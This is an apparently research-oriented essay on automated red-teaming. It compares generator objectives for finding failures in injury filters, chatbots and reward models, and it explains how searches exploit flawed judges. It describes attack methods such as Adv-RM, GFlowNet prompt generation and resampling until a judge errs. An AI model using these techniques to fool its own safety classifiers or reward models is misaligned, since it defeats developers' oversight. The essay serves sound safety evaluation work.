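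Some kinds of knowledge are easy to extract from a generator. One that makes images of a requested class can also classify images. For each class y, it multiplies p(x | y), the probability of producing image x given class y, by how common the class is, then picks the class with the highest result. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) tested such a model on whether the people in photographs had blond hair. The model reached 90% accuracy, averaged over the two classes, even though the images it generated had obvious flaws.

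This supports the idea that a generator's knowledge can be used for classification. It also shows that the quality of a generator's output is a poor measure of that knowledge. The same paper points out that mixing in the same proportion of samples from an unrelated generator for every class doesn't change the classifications, but makes the output look more and more like the other generator's.

### What a human label adds

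Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, told Ziegler that he didn't follow Redwood's reasoning. He said that training a generator to find a classifier's weaknesses also produces new human labels where the classifier fails, and asked why that wouldn't work.

Ziegler agreed that the claim had been "a little bit overstated". A generator could be a good way to explore, or to do active learning, in which a model helps choose the examples that people label. It could search for texts where the classifier's prediction is uncertain, or where a label would be especially useful. He still stood by the narrower claim that training shouldn't produce a generator that reliably makes the classifier fail if the generator starts from the same base model, or one that has roughly the same knowledge, and nobody adds much new data.

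The narrower claim is compatible with Filan's objection. Suppose a generator writes 1,000 strange texts that the classifier passes, and people find injuries in 50 of them. Neither model could have picked out those 50. The developer can now train the classifier on 50 confirmed failures and 950 confirmed harmless texts, which gives it new information even though the generator was unreliable.

Filan also suggested that someone might discover, without new labels, that a certain pattern in layer 19 of the network signals danger even though the classifier's verdict does not use it. Ziegler replied that ordinary training might be able to exploit the same information. Training changes the network's weights in small steps that each reduce the error on the training examples, so it should find a small change that would connect the pattern to the verdict. They agreed that there could be exceptions, such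 as an improvement that no series of small helpful steps leads to. Ziegler also suggested that comparing the model's internal computation with a more abstract understanding of the task might reveal something that training on individual examples would not.

### Knowing the answer from how the text was made

Even two identical models can have different information about a text if one of them wrote it. For example, a program that multiplies two large prime numbers has the factors of the result, but an identical program given only the result may be unable to find them. So a model that can reliably produce examples may not be able to recognise them, and the step from the second premise to the third can fail.

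A text generator can have the same advantage when it rewrites something that already has a label. Deng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens*, trained a generator to rewrite labelled safe and unsafe texts in English, French, German and Spanish. Each rewrite x̃ was supposed to keep the label y of its original. The generator's reward was

−log p(y | x̃),

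where p is the probability that the classifier gives to the original label. The reward is high when the classifier is confident in the opposite label. Deng and colleagues added the misclassified rewrites to the training data, retrained the classifier and repeated the process.

The classifier improved substantially in the three languages other than English after the first round. Its final average F1 score on six English tests was 74.9, compared with 63.4 for the best of the larger safety classifiers tested. (F1 penalises both misses and false alarms and has a maximum of 100.) A trained adversary can therefore be useful without anyone labelling its output. But the generator had 8 billion parameters and the classifier only 0.5 billion, so it's unclear how much of the benefit came from the known labels and how much from using a more knowledgeable generator.

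The labels are not checked, so the generator still earns a high reward when a rewrite loses the property it was meant to keep. The classifier then trains on a wrong label.

*BARRED* (2026) checks intended labels without people. Several language models debate whether each generated text deserves its label, and the texts that pass become training data for small classifiers that enforce a developer's own content rules. Removing the debate made the data worse, so the intended labels still needed checking. The debate did this with extra computation, whereas Redwood used people.

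### More computation for the judge

In a comment thread under dmz's post, Quintin Pope gave a small example of how much difference computation can make. He tested GPT-3 on the exploding-eyes snippet that Nate Thomas had written to fool Redwood's classifier. GPT-3 answered incorrectly when asked directly whether the text contained violence or injury. When Pope had it go through the text one step at a time, it marked the first three sentences as harmless and found the injury in the fourth.

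Thomas replied that he wasn't surprised a different model got the snippet right, since he had built the snippet to attack one particular classifier. He said the relevant question was how easily someone could find a failure by attacking the new model with the same tools. Pope responded that when GPT-3 answered directly, it made the same mistake as Redwood's classifier, so the difference came from the reasoning rather than the change of model.

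Thomas and Pope were answering different questions. Thomas was asking whether step-by-step reasoning makes a classifier hard to attack, and Pope's test can't settle that because nobody attacked the reasoning version. Pope's point matters more for the shared-knowledge argument. With the same weights, the model gave a better answer when it did more computation, so a judge could start from the same model as the target and still recognise some of its failures. But this is only one example, and Pope had adjusted the wording of the prompt. The more common instruction to "think step by step" often produced confused reasoning, and in Pope's example it ended with the wrong answer.

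Redwood could reply that the reasoning version should then become the classifier, but running it on every output may take too much compute. Its yes-or-no answer also doesn't come with a score on which to set a cautious threshold, so Pope suggested running the model n times and flagging the text if at least k runs find violence. Matching the threshold of about 0.2% that Redwood's filter used would take about 500 runs per text, with a single "yes" enough to flag it. Sam Marks, another commenter, proposed training a classifier to read the text together with the reasoning and give a score. That needs only one run, but it still takes more compute than classifying the text directly.

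### When one model plays both sides

The setup closest to Redwood's first premise uses the same network as attacker and target. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had one language model alternate between rewriting requests and answering them, while a separate model judged the results. The training reduced the success rate of attacks by up to 95% on models that had already had safety training.

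A model can evidently find inputs that it handles badly, even when the attacker and defender share every weight. But Liu and colleagues' setup gives the attacker two kinds of help that Redwood's argument leaves out. The attacker is given the original request, including whether it was harmful, while the defender gets only the rewritten version. The judge is also a different model, with knowledge of its own.

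Chatbots and classifiers also tend to fail for different reasons. A chatbot may answer a request that it would classify as harmful if asked. The shared-knowledge argument has little bearing on such failures, because the chatbot has the relevant knowledge but doesn't act on it. A classifier's only job is to recognise something, so its failures are more likely to come from missing knowledge.

Liu and colleagues also prove that if training reaches an equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its strategy, the defender will answer every prompt safely. This resembles Redwood's conclusion that no failures should be left to find. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an exact equilibrium is difficult to reach in practice. "Safely" here also means safely according to the judge, so even at equilibrium the defender could give unsafe answers that the judge wrongly considers safe.

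Many systems don't meet the first premise. The attacker in OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), for instance, started from a different model than its smaller defender, and it kept finding new attacks as the defenders learned to resist the old ones. Redwood acknowledged in its announcement that its own models didn't meet the premise either. It expected the premise to hold for the most powerful future models, whose developers would have no stronger model to use.

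### Redwood's attempt

According to the announcement, Redwood hadn't bothered to train a generator, but Ziegler and colleagues describe a related attempt in an appendix. The announcement may refer only to training a generator against a single classifier.

The researchers had no automatic way to tell whether a generated snippet contained an injury, so they trained two classifiers on somewhat different data and rewarded a language model for snippets that the two scored very differently. This is sound in principle, because a snippet either contains an injury or it doesn't. If the classifiers disagree, one of them is wrong, and the reward can be calculated without knowing which.

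They tried two methods of getting the language model to produce text that earns this reward. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) is a common reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far the model can change in each update. FUDGE leaves the language model unchanged and steers its choice of each word, using a second model that predicts whether the finished text will have the desired property.

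The generator produced snippets that at least one classifier got wrong. Often the mistake was a false alarm about a harmless snippet, but Redwood wanted injuries that a classifier had missed. The outputs also lacked variety (mode collapse). Ziegler and colleagues collected no rigorous data on the attempt, so its yield can't be compared with the 21% for paraphrases. They thought future efforts might do better, and Bukharin and colleagues later succeeded with a reward based on disagreement.

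The false alarms are easy to explain from Redwood's other results. On the ordinary test snippets, each of its four main classifiers missed only two or three injuries but raised roughly 25,000 false alarms. If two of these classifiers differed on just 1% of the false alarms, they would disagree about 250 harmless snippets and at most five injurious ones. These numbers are only a rough guide, because the generator's reward used different classifiers' scores instead of a threshold. But rewarding any disagreement does not steer a generator toward the rare disagreements about injurious snippets.

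So the attempt is weak evidence for the shared-knowledge argument. The generator found errors, but they were mostly the wrong kind and too similar to each other. A badly chosen reward and the usual difficulties of reinforcement learning could explain this at least as well as a lack of knowledge.

Disagreement between classifiers worked better for choosing among existing texts. Ziegler told AXRP that Redwood had people label texts on which several classifiers disagreed, and that this made better use of the labels, though the gain was too small to include in the paper. The classifiers shared a base model and differed only in their training settings and subsets of the data, but their disagreements still helped people find useful examples.

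### Errors that all the models share

A reward based on disagreement can't lead the generator to a mistake that both classifiers make. For example, Redwood's classifier labeled the exploding-eyes snippet harmless, and so did GPT-3 when it answered directly. If a generator had been rewarded for making the two disagree, it would have received almost nothing for writing this snippet, which was one of the most blatant failures anyone found in the project. It might still have written such a snippet by chance, but someone would have had to read it to notice the mistake.

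The strongest part of Redwood's argument is that the reward can't favour a failure over harmless text if no model in the system can recognise the failure and nothing about how the text was made reveals it.

Generating more data from the same source may not help much either. In *Generative Data Augmentation Without External Data*, Kua and Song (2026) trained image generators only on a classifier's existing training images, then added the generated images to the training set. They tested four kinds of generator and four kinds of classifier on six image datasets. Accuracy sometimes rose and sometimes fell, and ordinary changes to the real images, such as flipping and cropping, matched most of the largest gains.

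The experiment didn't use these generators to look for failures, so it tests only whether a generator can help a classifier without new data. Sometimes it can, so the classifiers hadn't learned everything they could from their data. Kua and Song also prove that the improvement can't exceed the gap between the classifier and the best possible classifier of its type. A generator couldn't improve a classifier that had already closed this gap, which is the case Redwood's argument in effect assumes.

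Human labels don't have this limit, because people can recognise injuries that every model misses. The generator also doesn't have to be reliable. At Redwood's prices, labelling its output would cost no more than tool-assisted rewriting even if the generator were wrong 23 times out of 24. It could therefore be worth using even if it were no better than the classifier at recognising injuries.

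## What the generator should be told to maximise

The generator is trained to maximise its objective, a formula that scores each candidate input. Labellers can only find failures among the inputs they see, and those inputs depend on the objective. Most objectives combine scores from the target model and one or more judge models, and differ mainly in what happens when those models are wrong.

### Five objectives and four candidates

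Suppose the target is an injury filter and the judge is a second classifier. Each estimates the probability that a text describes an injury. Consider four texts:

- A scores 0.1 on the target and 0.9 on the judge, and it does describe an injury. It is a real failure.
- B has the same two scores but is harmless. The judge has raised a false alarm.
- C scores 0.5 on both models because the text is ambiguous.
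- D scores 0.05 on both models but describes an injury. It is a failure that they both miss.

Write f for the target's score (a probability here, not a yes or no), J for the judge's score and p̄ for the average of the two. The uncertainty of a yes-or-no prediction, measured in bits, is its entropy:

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

This is 1 when p is 0.5 and 0 when p is 0 or 1. The table shows how five common objectives score the four texts.

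| Objective | Formula | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's score | J | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Judge's score minus target's | J − f | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Disagreement | size of J − f | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Entropy of the average | h(p̄) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.29 |
| Mutual information | h(p̄) − ½[h(J) + h(f)] | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0 | 0 |

A and B have the same two scores, and every formula here uses only those scores, so someone has to read the texts to tell A and B apart. D comes last or joint last in every row, so none of these objectives would lead a generator to it.

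### The judge's score

Perez and colleagues used the simplest objective, the expected judge score E[r(x, y)], but in training their reward was −log(1 − r(x, y)), or a fixed −3 if the generator's text had no question mark. The logarithm heavily rewards scores close to 1, so raising the judge's score from 0.9 to 0.99 adds as much reward as raising it from 0 to 0.9.

The target was a chatbot with 280 billion parameters, and a 1.4-billion-parameter model from the same family classified whether its replies were offensive. Before any training, 3.7% of the generator's questions drew a reply classified as offensive. Reinforcement learning raised this to more than 40%, but 78% of the resulting questions contained the word "invisible", because the generator had learned to ask what the chatbot would do if it were invisible.

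This objective does not distinguish B from A. The formula also leaves out f, so when the target is a classifier, the generator gets the same reward for an obvious injury that the target already flags as for one it misses. This isn't a problem with a chatbot, because a bad reply is itself a failure.

### The gap between the judge and the target

Subtracting the target's score removes the texts that the target already catches. Song and colleagues' image search rewards a similar gap.

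J − f does not reward the generator for finding the target's false alarms, whereas Redwood's disagreement reward did. If the target scores a harmless text 0.9 and the judge scores it 0.1, the disagreement is 0.8 but J − f is −0.8.

Maximising the gap between the two models' scores doesn't rule out the judge's false alarms. Suppose the generator can reach 100 texts that are real failures and 1,000 that are false alarms. Since the objective can't distinguish them, about 9% of what the generator finds will be real failures, however large the gap. The objective works well only if the judge is usually right when the two models differ.

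### Disagreement, entropy and mutual information

Maximising disagreement between models suits a developer who has no reason to trust one model over another. Entropy and mutual information come from active learning, where developers use them to choose the inputs whose labels will improve a model most.

Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, start from uncertainty about the model itself. Let θ stand for the model's parameters and D for the data labelled so far. The best text x to label next is the one whose label y is expected to reduce that uncertainty most:

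H[θ | D] − E_y H[θ | x, y, D].

Computing this directly would mean updating the model for every candidate and every possible answer. But the same quantity, called the mutual information between the label and the model, can be written the other way round:

H[y | x, D] − E_θ H[y | x, θ].

The first term is the entropy of the average prediction, and the second is the average entropy of the predictions from individual versions of the model. Computing them requires only those versions' scores on x. The difference between the terms is high when each version is confident but the versions disagree. Houlsby and colleagues named this method Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement (BALD).

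Text A shows where the 0.53 bits come from. Suppose that before anyone reads it, the target and the judge are equally likely to be the better model, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. The judge assigns a probability of 0.9 to an injury and the target assigns 0.1, so if a person finds an injury, the odds shift to 9 to 1 in the judge's favour. The remaining uncertainty is h(0.1), or 0.47 bits, so the label is worth 0.53 bits. If the person finds no injury, as with B, the odds shift just as far towards the target. A label on B is therefore worth as much as one on A, although only A is a failure.

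A label on C has no value by this measure, because both models gave each answer the same probability. Entropy alone would rank C as high as A. Houlsby and colleagues cite experiments in which such a criterion kept choosing points near the decision boundary or in noisy regions. The criterion was designed for predicting quantities with a constant amount of noise, where the second term of the formula is the same for every candidate and so doesn't affect the ranking. In classification, some inputs are much noisier than others, and a search that ignores this will collect images like Lang and Baum's blurs between a 5 and a 7.

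However, mutual information can undervalue text C. It is zero when both classifiers score a text 0.5, whether the text is ambiguous or the classifiers have never seen anything like it. In the second case, a person might find the text easy to label, and the label would be useful.

The zero for D is a more serious error. A label would reveal that both models are badly wrong, but the formula counts only information about which of them is better, and they are equally bad. The formula assumes that one of the models under consideration is right.

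*Galaxy Zoo* (2019) uses the same formula to choose which galaxies people should label, and describes it as selecting for "confident disagreement between possible models". Labelling in batches causes a practical problem. According to *BatchBALD* (2019), the method was meant for choosing one example and retraining immediately, but in practice users take the top-scoring examples and add up their individual scores. For 100 near-copies of A, the sum would be 53 bits, although there is only 1 bit to learn about which of two models is better. A generator with mode collapse could fill a whole batch with such near-copies.

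### Attacking one judge with another

Bukharin and colleagues tested a weighted version of the gap between two models' scores. Their method, Adv-RM, attacks a reward model, which scores a chatbot's replies for quality. A failure is a bad reply that gets a high score. Let R₁ be the score from the reward model under attack and R₂ that from a second reward model, both rescaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

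The first objective considered was to maximise the disagreement between the two scores while keeping R₁ above a threshold T(x), the average score of an ordinary model's replies to prompt x. But two reward models can disagree about a good reply. A reply with scores of 3 and 1 has a disagreement of 2, the same as a reply with scores of 1 and −1, even though the second reply is much more likely to be bad.

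Adv-RM therefore maximises

R₁(x, y) − λR₂(x, y), subject to R₁(x, y) > T(x).

Bukharin and colleagues tried values of 8, 10 and 12 for λ. At λ = 10, the reply with scores of 3 and 1 gets −7, and the reply with scores of 1 and −1 gets 11. With weights this large, the search mostly lowers R₂, while the threshold keeps R₁ from falling with it. A reply that misses the threshold gets a reward of R₁ minus a penalty large enough to rank it below every reply that passes, so the generator can still improve its reward by raising R₁ until the reply passes.

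After training, a filter keeps a reply only if it passes the threshold and its value of R₁ − λR₂ is more than 1.96 standard deviations above the average for ordinary replies. If the values for ordinary replies are normally distributed, about 2.5% of them would be that high.

Bukharin and colleagues tested whether disagreement between reward models indicates a bad reply, using a simulation in which a large reward model stood in for human judgement. They trained two smaller reward models on its preferences, using different random seeds. The correlation between the smaller models' disagreement and true quality was −0.05 on ordinary replies and −0.70 on replies that Adv-RM had generated. Very large disagreement is therefore a strong sign of a bad reply, but a developer who sent the most disputed ordinary replies to labellers would probably find few more bad ones than by choosing at random.

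In the simulation, a strict success meant that R₁ was above average while true quality was more than 1.96 standard deviations below it. Adv-RM achieved this on 93% of training prompts. Each part of the objective mattered:

| Version | Strict successes |
|---|---|
| Full method | 93% |
| Without the filter | 73% |
| With equal weights on the two reward models | 16% |
| Without the threshold on R₁ | 0% |

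Without the threshold, the generator could presumably get a high reward most easily by writing something that both models rate as terrible, which isn't a failure of either model.

They also attacked three of the best reward models available at the time, and asked four people to compare the adversarial replies with ordinary ones. The annotators judged 50 pairs for each method without knowing which method had produced a reply, and could call two replies equally good. Two language models made the same comparison on 128 prompts. The table shows how often each kind of evaluator agreed that the reward model had preferred the worse reply.

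| Reward model under attack | People | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron, 340 billion | 79% | 76% | 82% |

The best of the other attacks that people evaluated succeeded 24% of the time. The models' failures were often silly. The Skywork model gave high scores to replies that just repeated the prompt, Llama-Nemotron gave them to long replies with gibberish in the middle, and the largest model gave them to replies without punctuation.

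The attack's success rate was 83% according to human labels but only 24% when Llama 405B was the judge. Part of the gap comes from a stricter rule for language models, whose preferences counted only if they stayed the same when the two replies swapped places. Bukharin and colleagues also suspect that the adversarial replies fooled the language models.

For retraining, though, they assumed that every adversarial reply was worse than an ordinary one. The human results suggest that up to about a fifth of the training pairs could be wrong or too close to call. At Redwood's 33 cents a label, checking each round's pairs once would have cost around $330. Comparing two long replies takes more work than reading a snippet, but even several times that price would be small compared with the cost of training.

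Bad replies that both reward models overrate are the equivalent of D, and human checking would not help with them. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that their search can miss these replies, as Redwood's could.

### Asking a person about imagined behaviour

Adv-RM relies on the second model to recognise failures. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) presents ReQueST, short for "reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization". This method searches for examples whose labels should improve the judge, then asks a person to label them. The judge is a reward model that learns what a user wants from, say, a self-driving car, and the aim is to teach it about crashes without causing any.

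The method works like this:

1. The developer trains a generative model on recordings of past behaviour. It learns which situations are likely and what follows from each action.
2. A search uses this model to construct imagined sequences of behaviour that score highly on an acquisition function, a formula for how useful a label would be.
3. The user labels each step of the sequence as good, neutral or unsafe.
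4. The developer retrains the judge, an ensemble of four classifiers, and repeats the process until the user is satisfied with what the judge has learned.

Ideally, the acquisition function would measure how much the user's label improves the final system's performance. Nobody can compute that for realistic tasks, so ReQueST uses four substitutes and runs a separate search for each.

| What the search maximises | Formula | Purpose |
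|---|---|---|
| Predicted reward | Σ R̂ | Find bad behaviour that the judge overrates |
| Negative predicted reward | −Σ R̂ | Collect more examples of unsafe behaviour |
| Uncertainty | average of KL(pᵢ ‖ p̄) | Find behaviour on which the ensemble disagrees |
| Novelty | distance from labelled examples | Cover what nobody has labelled yet |

R̂ is the judge's predicted reward for a single step. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, in this case how far each classifier's prediction pᵢ is from the ensemble's average p̄. Reddy and colleagues say in a footnote that they did not compare this measure with mutual information. The two are identical when all the classifiers are weighted equally, because the average divergence expands to the entropy of p̄ minus the average entropy of the pᵢ, which is the mutual information.

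In one experiment, a simulated agent had to reach a goal and avoid a trap. It started in the lower left of a square, and the early examples showed it moving up and right towards the goal, so the judge wrongly predicted even higher reward further up and right. Searches for high predicted reward led straight to the upper right corner. The simulated user labelled it neutral, and the judge stopped overrating it. By the end, the judge identified every unsafe state. Agents trained with the comparison methods, which collected labels only for behaviour in the training environment, failed 75% of the time.

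Reddy and colleagues also removed the searches one at a time. In the navigation task, results got worse only when they dropped uncertainty. In a car-racing game, dropping the search for low predicted reward hurt most, because ordinary driving contained few examples of going off the road. With handwritten digits, novelty helped at first but hurt once the judge had enough labels, because the search kept producing similar-looking digits. All the labels came from programs that knew the right answer, so these comparisons don't account for the mistakes people make on strange inputs.

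Searching for high predicted reward is the opposite of normal red teaming. It means finding the texts the judge rates highest and checking whether any are bad. D would score well on this objective because both models classify it as harmless with high confidence. Every ordinary harmless text would too, so the approach suits a judge that makes large, systematic errors better than one that misses an injury once in 30,000 texts.

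Rahtz, Varma and colleagues repeated the idea with real people in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022). Their agent collected apples in a 3D world where it could fall off an edge or, in another version, bump into blocks it was supposed to leave alone. Twenty contractors explored the world for eight hours each to provide data for the generative model. One contractor then watched 500 clips that the model generated from random actions and drew a curve for each, showing how good or bad every moment was. The researchers trained a reward model on these curves and used it to create 200 more clips, half with the highest predicted reward they could find and half with the lowest. The contractor labelled those too.

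In the version with the edge, the method resulted in 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events than standard reinforcement learning. Contractors caused most of the remaining ones through mistakes while exploring. The agent ate two of the three apples on average, so it hadn't become safe by doing nothing.

Labelling took 10 hours, compared with 160 for exploring the world. A text generator can skip that exploration because it can start from a pretrained language model.

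### Keeping the inputs natural

Every objective so far can lead the generator to produce nonsense, because a model's scores are often least reliable on nonsense. Users rarely type such inputs, so failures on them matter less, and labellers struggle to judge them. Developers therefore add a term that rewards inputs for looking normal.

ReQueST maximises A(τ) + w log p(τ), where A is the acquisition function, p(τ) is the generative model's probability for the sequence τ, and w sets how much realism counts. The best w depended on the task. In car racing, only realistic sequences worked well, but Reddy and colleagues designed the navigation task so that reaching the trap required unrealistic ones.

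With language models, the usual choice is a KL penalty. The generator π earns

E[R(y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where R(y) is the judge's score for the target's reply, π_ref is the original language model and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty grows as the generator favours texts that the original model would rarely write. If the generator always writes the same text, the divergence is −log π_ref(x). For a question to which the original model gives a probability of e⁻⁶⁰, which is plausible for a sentence of about 20 words, that is 60.

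The penalty thus discourages both gibberish and repetition, but only crudely. With β = 0.001, the collapsed generator in this example would lose only 0.06, while the judge's score can add up to 1. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, used that value of β and tried others. Raising it made the test inputs more varied but less effective, and no value they tried achieved both variety and effectiveness. Perez and colleagues found the same trade-off. Their "invisible" questions came from the weakest penalty they tried, and a stronger one gave questions about as varied and as difficult as those of paid human adversaries.

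Hong and colleagues also used a public classifier to estimate the probability that an input was gibberish, and subtracted it from the reward. The generator easily learned to keep this penalty low. But the classifier is also a learned model, so a search can find its mistakes too.

Another option is to reward the input's probability directly. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming*, multiply a toxicity term by a naturalness term:

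R(x) = exp{(1/β) E[log p(toxic | x, y)]} × p_ref(x)^(1/γ).

Because the terms are multiplied, a prompt needs to do reasonably well on both. The constants β and γ control how sharply a low score on each term lowers the product, and they proved hard to balance. Lee and colleagues warn that if the toxicity term dominates, the generator is likely to settle on inputs that score well only because of quirks in the toxicity classifier. If naturalness dominates, the prompts stop being toxic. Lee and colleagues give three grammatical prompts with almost equal toxicity scores but logarithmic naturalness scores of −83, −88 and −26. The prompt with by far the highest naturalness score, −26, is a ten-word request for a plan to disrupt a pharmacy's work. The other two are longer and more unusual, and both qualities lower a total probability.

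Hardy, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *ASTPrompter*, remove most of the effect of length by dividing the log-probability by the number of tokens (words or parts of words). They also measure it with the target itself, so the search favours prompts that the target could easily have written. Their reward is

α R(s′) + ζ R(a, s′) + γ log p_target(a | s) / length(a),

where s is the conversation so far, a is the generator's addition, s′ is the target's continuation and R is the safety classifier's score. The second term catches exchanges that are harmful only when the two parts are read together.

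Hardy and colleagues could trade naturalness against attack success by varying γ. At one setting, Llama Guard classified 39% of the target's continuations as unsafe, compared with 7.4% for the best alternative. The prompts remained fairly ordinary, with an average negative log-probability per token of 3.67, against 3.07 for prompts from an untrained generator. But Llama Guard also provided the reward, so a natural-sounding prompt would have counted as a success even if the classifier had wrongly flagged the target's continuation.

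### Keeping them varied

A generator that has found one good attack has no reason to look for another if its reward depends only on the judge's score. Hong and colleagues give it a reason by adding two kinds of term to the KL-penalised objective:

−λ_E log π(x) + λ₁B₁(x) + λ₂B₂(x).

The first term, an entropy bonus, rewards the generator for being less predictable. B₁ falls when an input shares sequences of words with earlier inputs, and B₂ falls when its meaning is similar to theirs. Both compare each input with everything the generator has produced during training, so an attack becomes less rewarding each time the generator repeats it.

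The entropy bonus did little by itself. The comparisons with earlier inputs helped more, and all three terms together gave the most variety. The share of toxic replies stayed about the same as without these terms when the target was a model that continues film reviews. It rose with two instruction-following models, probably because the generator explored more before converging.

Hong and colleagues then attacked Llama 2, a chatbot with extensive safety training, and reported 196 prompts that drew toxic replies. The replies quoted in the main text are poor answers, but hardly anyone would call them toxic, so of the four candidates they match B. When asked for the most important thing a child can do for a parent, the chatbot politely objected that children can't do anything for their parents, and the toxicity classifier gave this reply an 85% probability of being toxic. The classifier gave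 94% to its reply to a muddled question about becoming a doctor, which explained that language models can't be doctors.

Sixteen people also spent five minutes each trying to make the chatbot produce toxic text, and none of their 100 attempts scored above 50%. Hong and colleagues see this as evidence that automated search finds what people overlook. It could equally mean the people were looking for toxic replies while the generator had found the classifier's mistakes. Labelling the 196 replies to check would have cost about $65 at Redwood's price.

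When Lee and colleagues tried the same kind of novelty reward against Llama 2, they found no prompt that scored above 0.2. They used Llama Guard as the judge instead of Hong and colleagues' classifier, which may explain part of the difference. One classifier can mislabel a polite but odd reply that another labels correctly.

Lee and colleagues' own solution changes what training aims for. A normal reinforcement learning method looks for the prompt with the highest reward. Theirs, a generative flow network or GFlowNet, learns to produce each prompt with a probability proportional to its reward. If two prompts have rewards of 1.0 and 0.9, a maximiser would end up writing only the better one, while a GFlowNet would write them 53% and 47% of the time. Training minimises

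(log[Z p(x) / R(x)])²,

where p(x) is the generator's probability of writing x and Z is a learned constant. This is zero for every prompt exactly when p(x) = R(x)/Z.

On targets with safety training, the GFlowNet alone found too few successful prompts. Lee and colleagues therefore saved the best prompts it generated during training and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on them. For one target, the GFlowNet stage took nearly 42 hours and the fine-tuning took about two.

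The table shows results for generators trained against Gemma-2b-it, a small Google chatbot. The last column gives the share of the same prompts that worked on a version of Llama 2. Llama Guard made all the judgements.

| Training method | Success on Gemma | Success on Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, no variety term | 98% | 0% |
| With novelty reward | 0% | 0% |
| GFlowNet | 12% | 5% |
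| GFlowNet, then fine-tuning | 85% | 27% |

The 98% comes from a generator that wrote almost the same prompt every time. It would be the best method judged by yield alone, but someone labelling its output would learn about only one failure. Casper and colleagues' generator behaved much the same way without its diversity bonus.

Generating varied prompts also limits the harm from errors in the judge. Suppose the judge gives top scores to ten kinds of prompt, but four of them are false alarms. A generator that settles on a single kind has a 40% chance of producing only false alarms. If it samples all ten equally, about 60% of its prompts will expose real failures. Labellers will then see six kinds of real failure and four kinds of false alarm, which can be used to train the judge.

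Perez and colleagues got some of this benefit more simply, without reinforcement learning, by putting five earlier questions into the generator's instructions as examples. They chose each question with probability proportional to e^(r/T), where r is its judge score and T was 0.1. A question with a score of 0.9 was about 3,000 times as likely to be picked as one with a score of 0.1, but no single question could dominate the examples. The new questions drew more offensive replies than the original ones and were about as varied.

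### Failures to report and labels to learn from

A developer may want a list of failures to fix or publish, or may want labels that make the judge more accurate. The generator needs a different objective for each aim. Suppose two candidate judges both give a chatbot's reply a 95% probability of being harmful. The reply is a strong candidate for the list, but the mutual information between its label and the choice of judge is zero, because both judges make the same prediction. If the judges disagree about another reply and a human labels it harmless, it doesn't belong on the list, but the label helps correct the judge that rated it harmful.

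If the goal is a list of failures, a sensible objective is the judge's score, or the amount by which it exceeds the target's score when the target is a classifier, with terms for naturalness and variety. Yield is then a fair measure of success, provided that near-copies count once. If the goal is to improve the judge, mutual information or ReQueST's mixture of searches makes more sense, and yield is a poor measure of success. A batch with a yield of 10% may be very useful if the judge was wrongly sure that the other 90% were failures.

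Naturalness also matters less for the second aim. A chatbot's responses to garbled text aren't worth reporting, but a search will reach such text, and a judge trained without labels for it may score it highly. Some of the labels should therefore go to inputs that no user would write. Casper and colleagues' "neither" label served this purpose for outputs that made no clear claim.

Both aims suffer if the generator never produces D. Labelling random output would eventually find such failures, at a cost like Redwood's $10,000 each. Paraphrasing known failures costs less, because it doesn't depend on the target or the judge detecting the injury.

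## How a search exploits the judge, and how fresh labels reveal it

A judge that is usually right can still mislead a search, because the search keeps only what the judge flags. Judge exploitation happens when most of the flagged candidates are the judge's mistakes, as with the CREAK and ChatGPT-labelled judges.

A search can exploit the judge in two ways. If the developer trains a generator on the judge's score, the generator learns to produce what the judge overrates. If the search makes enough attempts, the judge will eventually mislabel a harmless one, even though nothing steered the search towards the mistake. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of the judges that researchers use to measure jailbreaks, introduces the terms "explicit" and "implicit" judge hacking for these, respectively.

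### Trying until the judge makes a mistake

Suppose the target never fails, and the judge wrongly flags a share b of its outputs. The chance of at least one false alarm in N attempts is

1 − (1 − b)^N.

If b is 0.1%, a single attempt almost never produces a false alarm, but 1,000 attempts produce at least one 63% of the time. A test with 100 harmful requests and 1,000 attempts at each would report about 63 successful attacks on a perfectly safe model. With 10,000 attempts at each, it would report practically all 100.

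This assumes false alarms are equally likely for every request. If a tenth of the requests produced all of them, at a rate of 1% each, the test would report only about 10 successes. A judge's average error rate is therefore not enough to predict how many false successes a search will report.

Real failures accumulate in the same way, which makes attacks hard to compare. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, sent 160 plain requests to the chatbot Llama 2 7B, 50 times each, at a high randomness setting. Their judge flagged at least one reply for 83% of the requests. An earlier study had reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak methods, also with about 50 attempts per request, but had tried the plain requests only once. The two studies used different judges, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable, but much of the apparent advantage of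 jailbreak methods may come from the extra attempts.

Some of the 83% may also be false alarms. The evaluators in *AI Security Leaderboard* wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless responses, and at that rate 50 attempts would produce at least one false success for 69% of requests.

A success that took many attempts is less likely to be real. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) reports this for programming problems, where automatic tests acted as the judge. The false-positive rate rose with the number of attempts, even though the attempts were independent. Models solved the easy problems early, and on the hard ones that remained, a program that passed the tests was more likely to be wrong.

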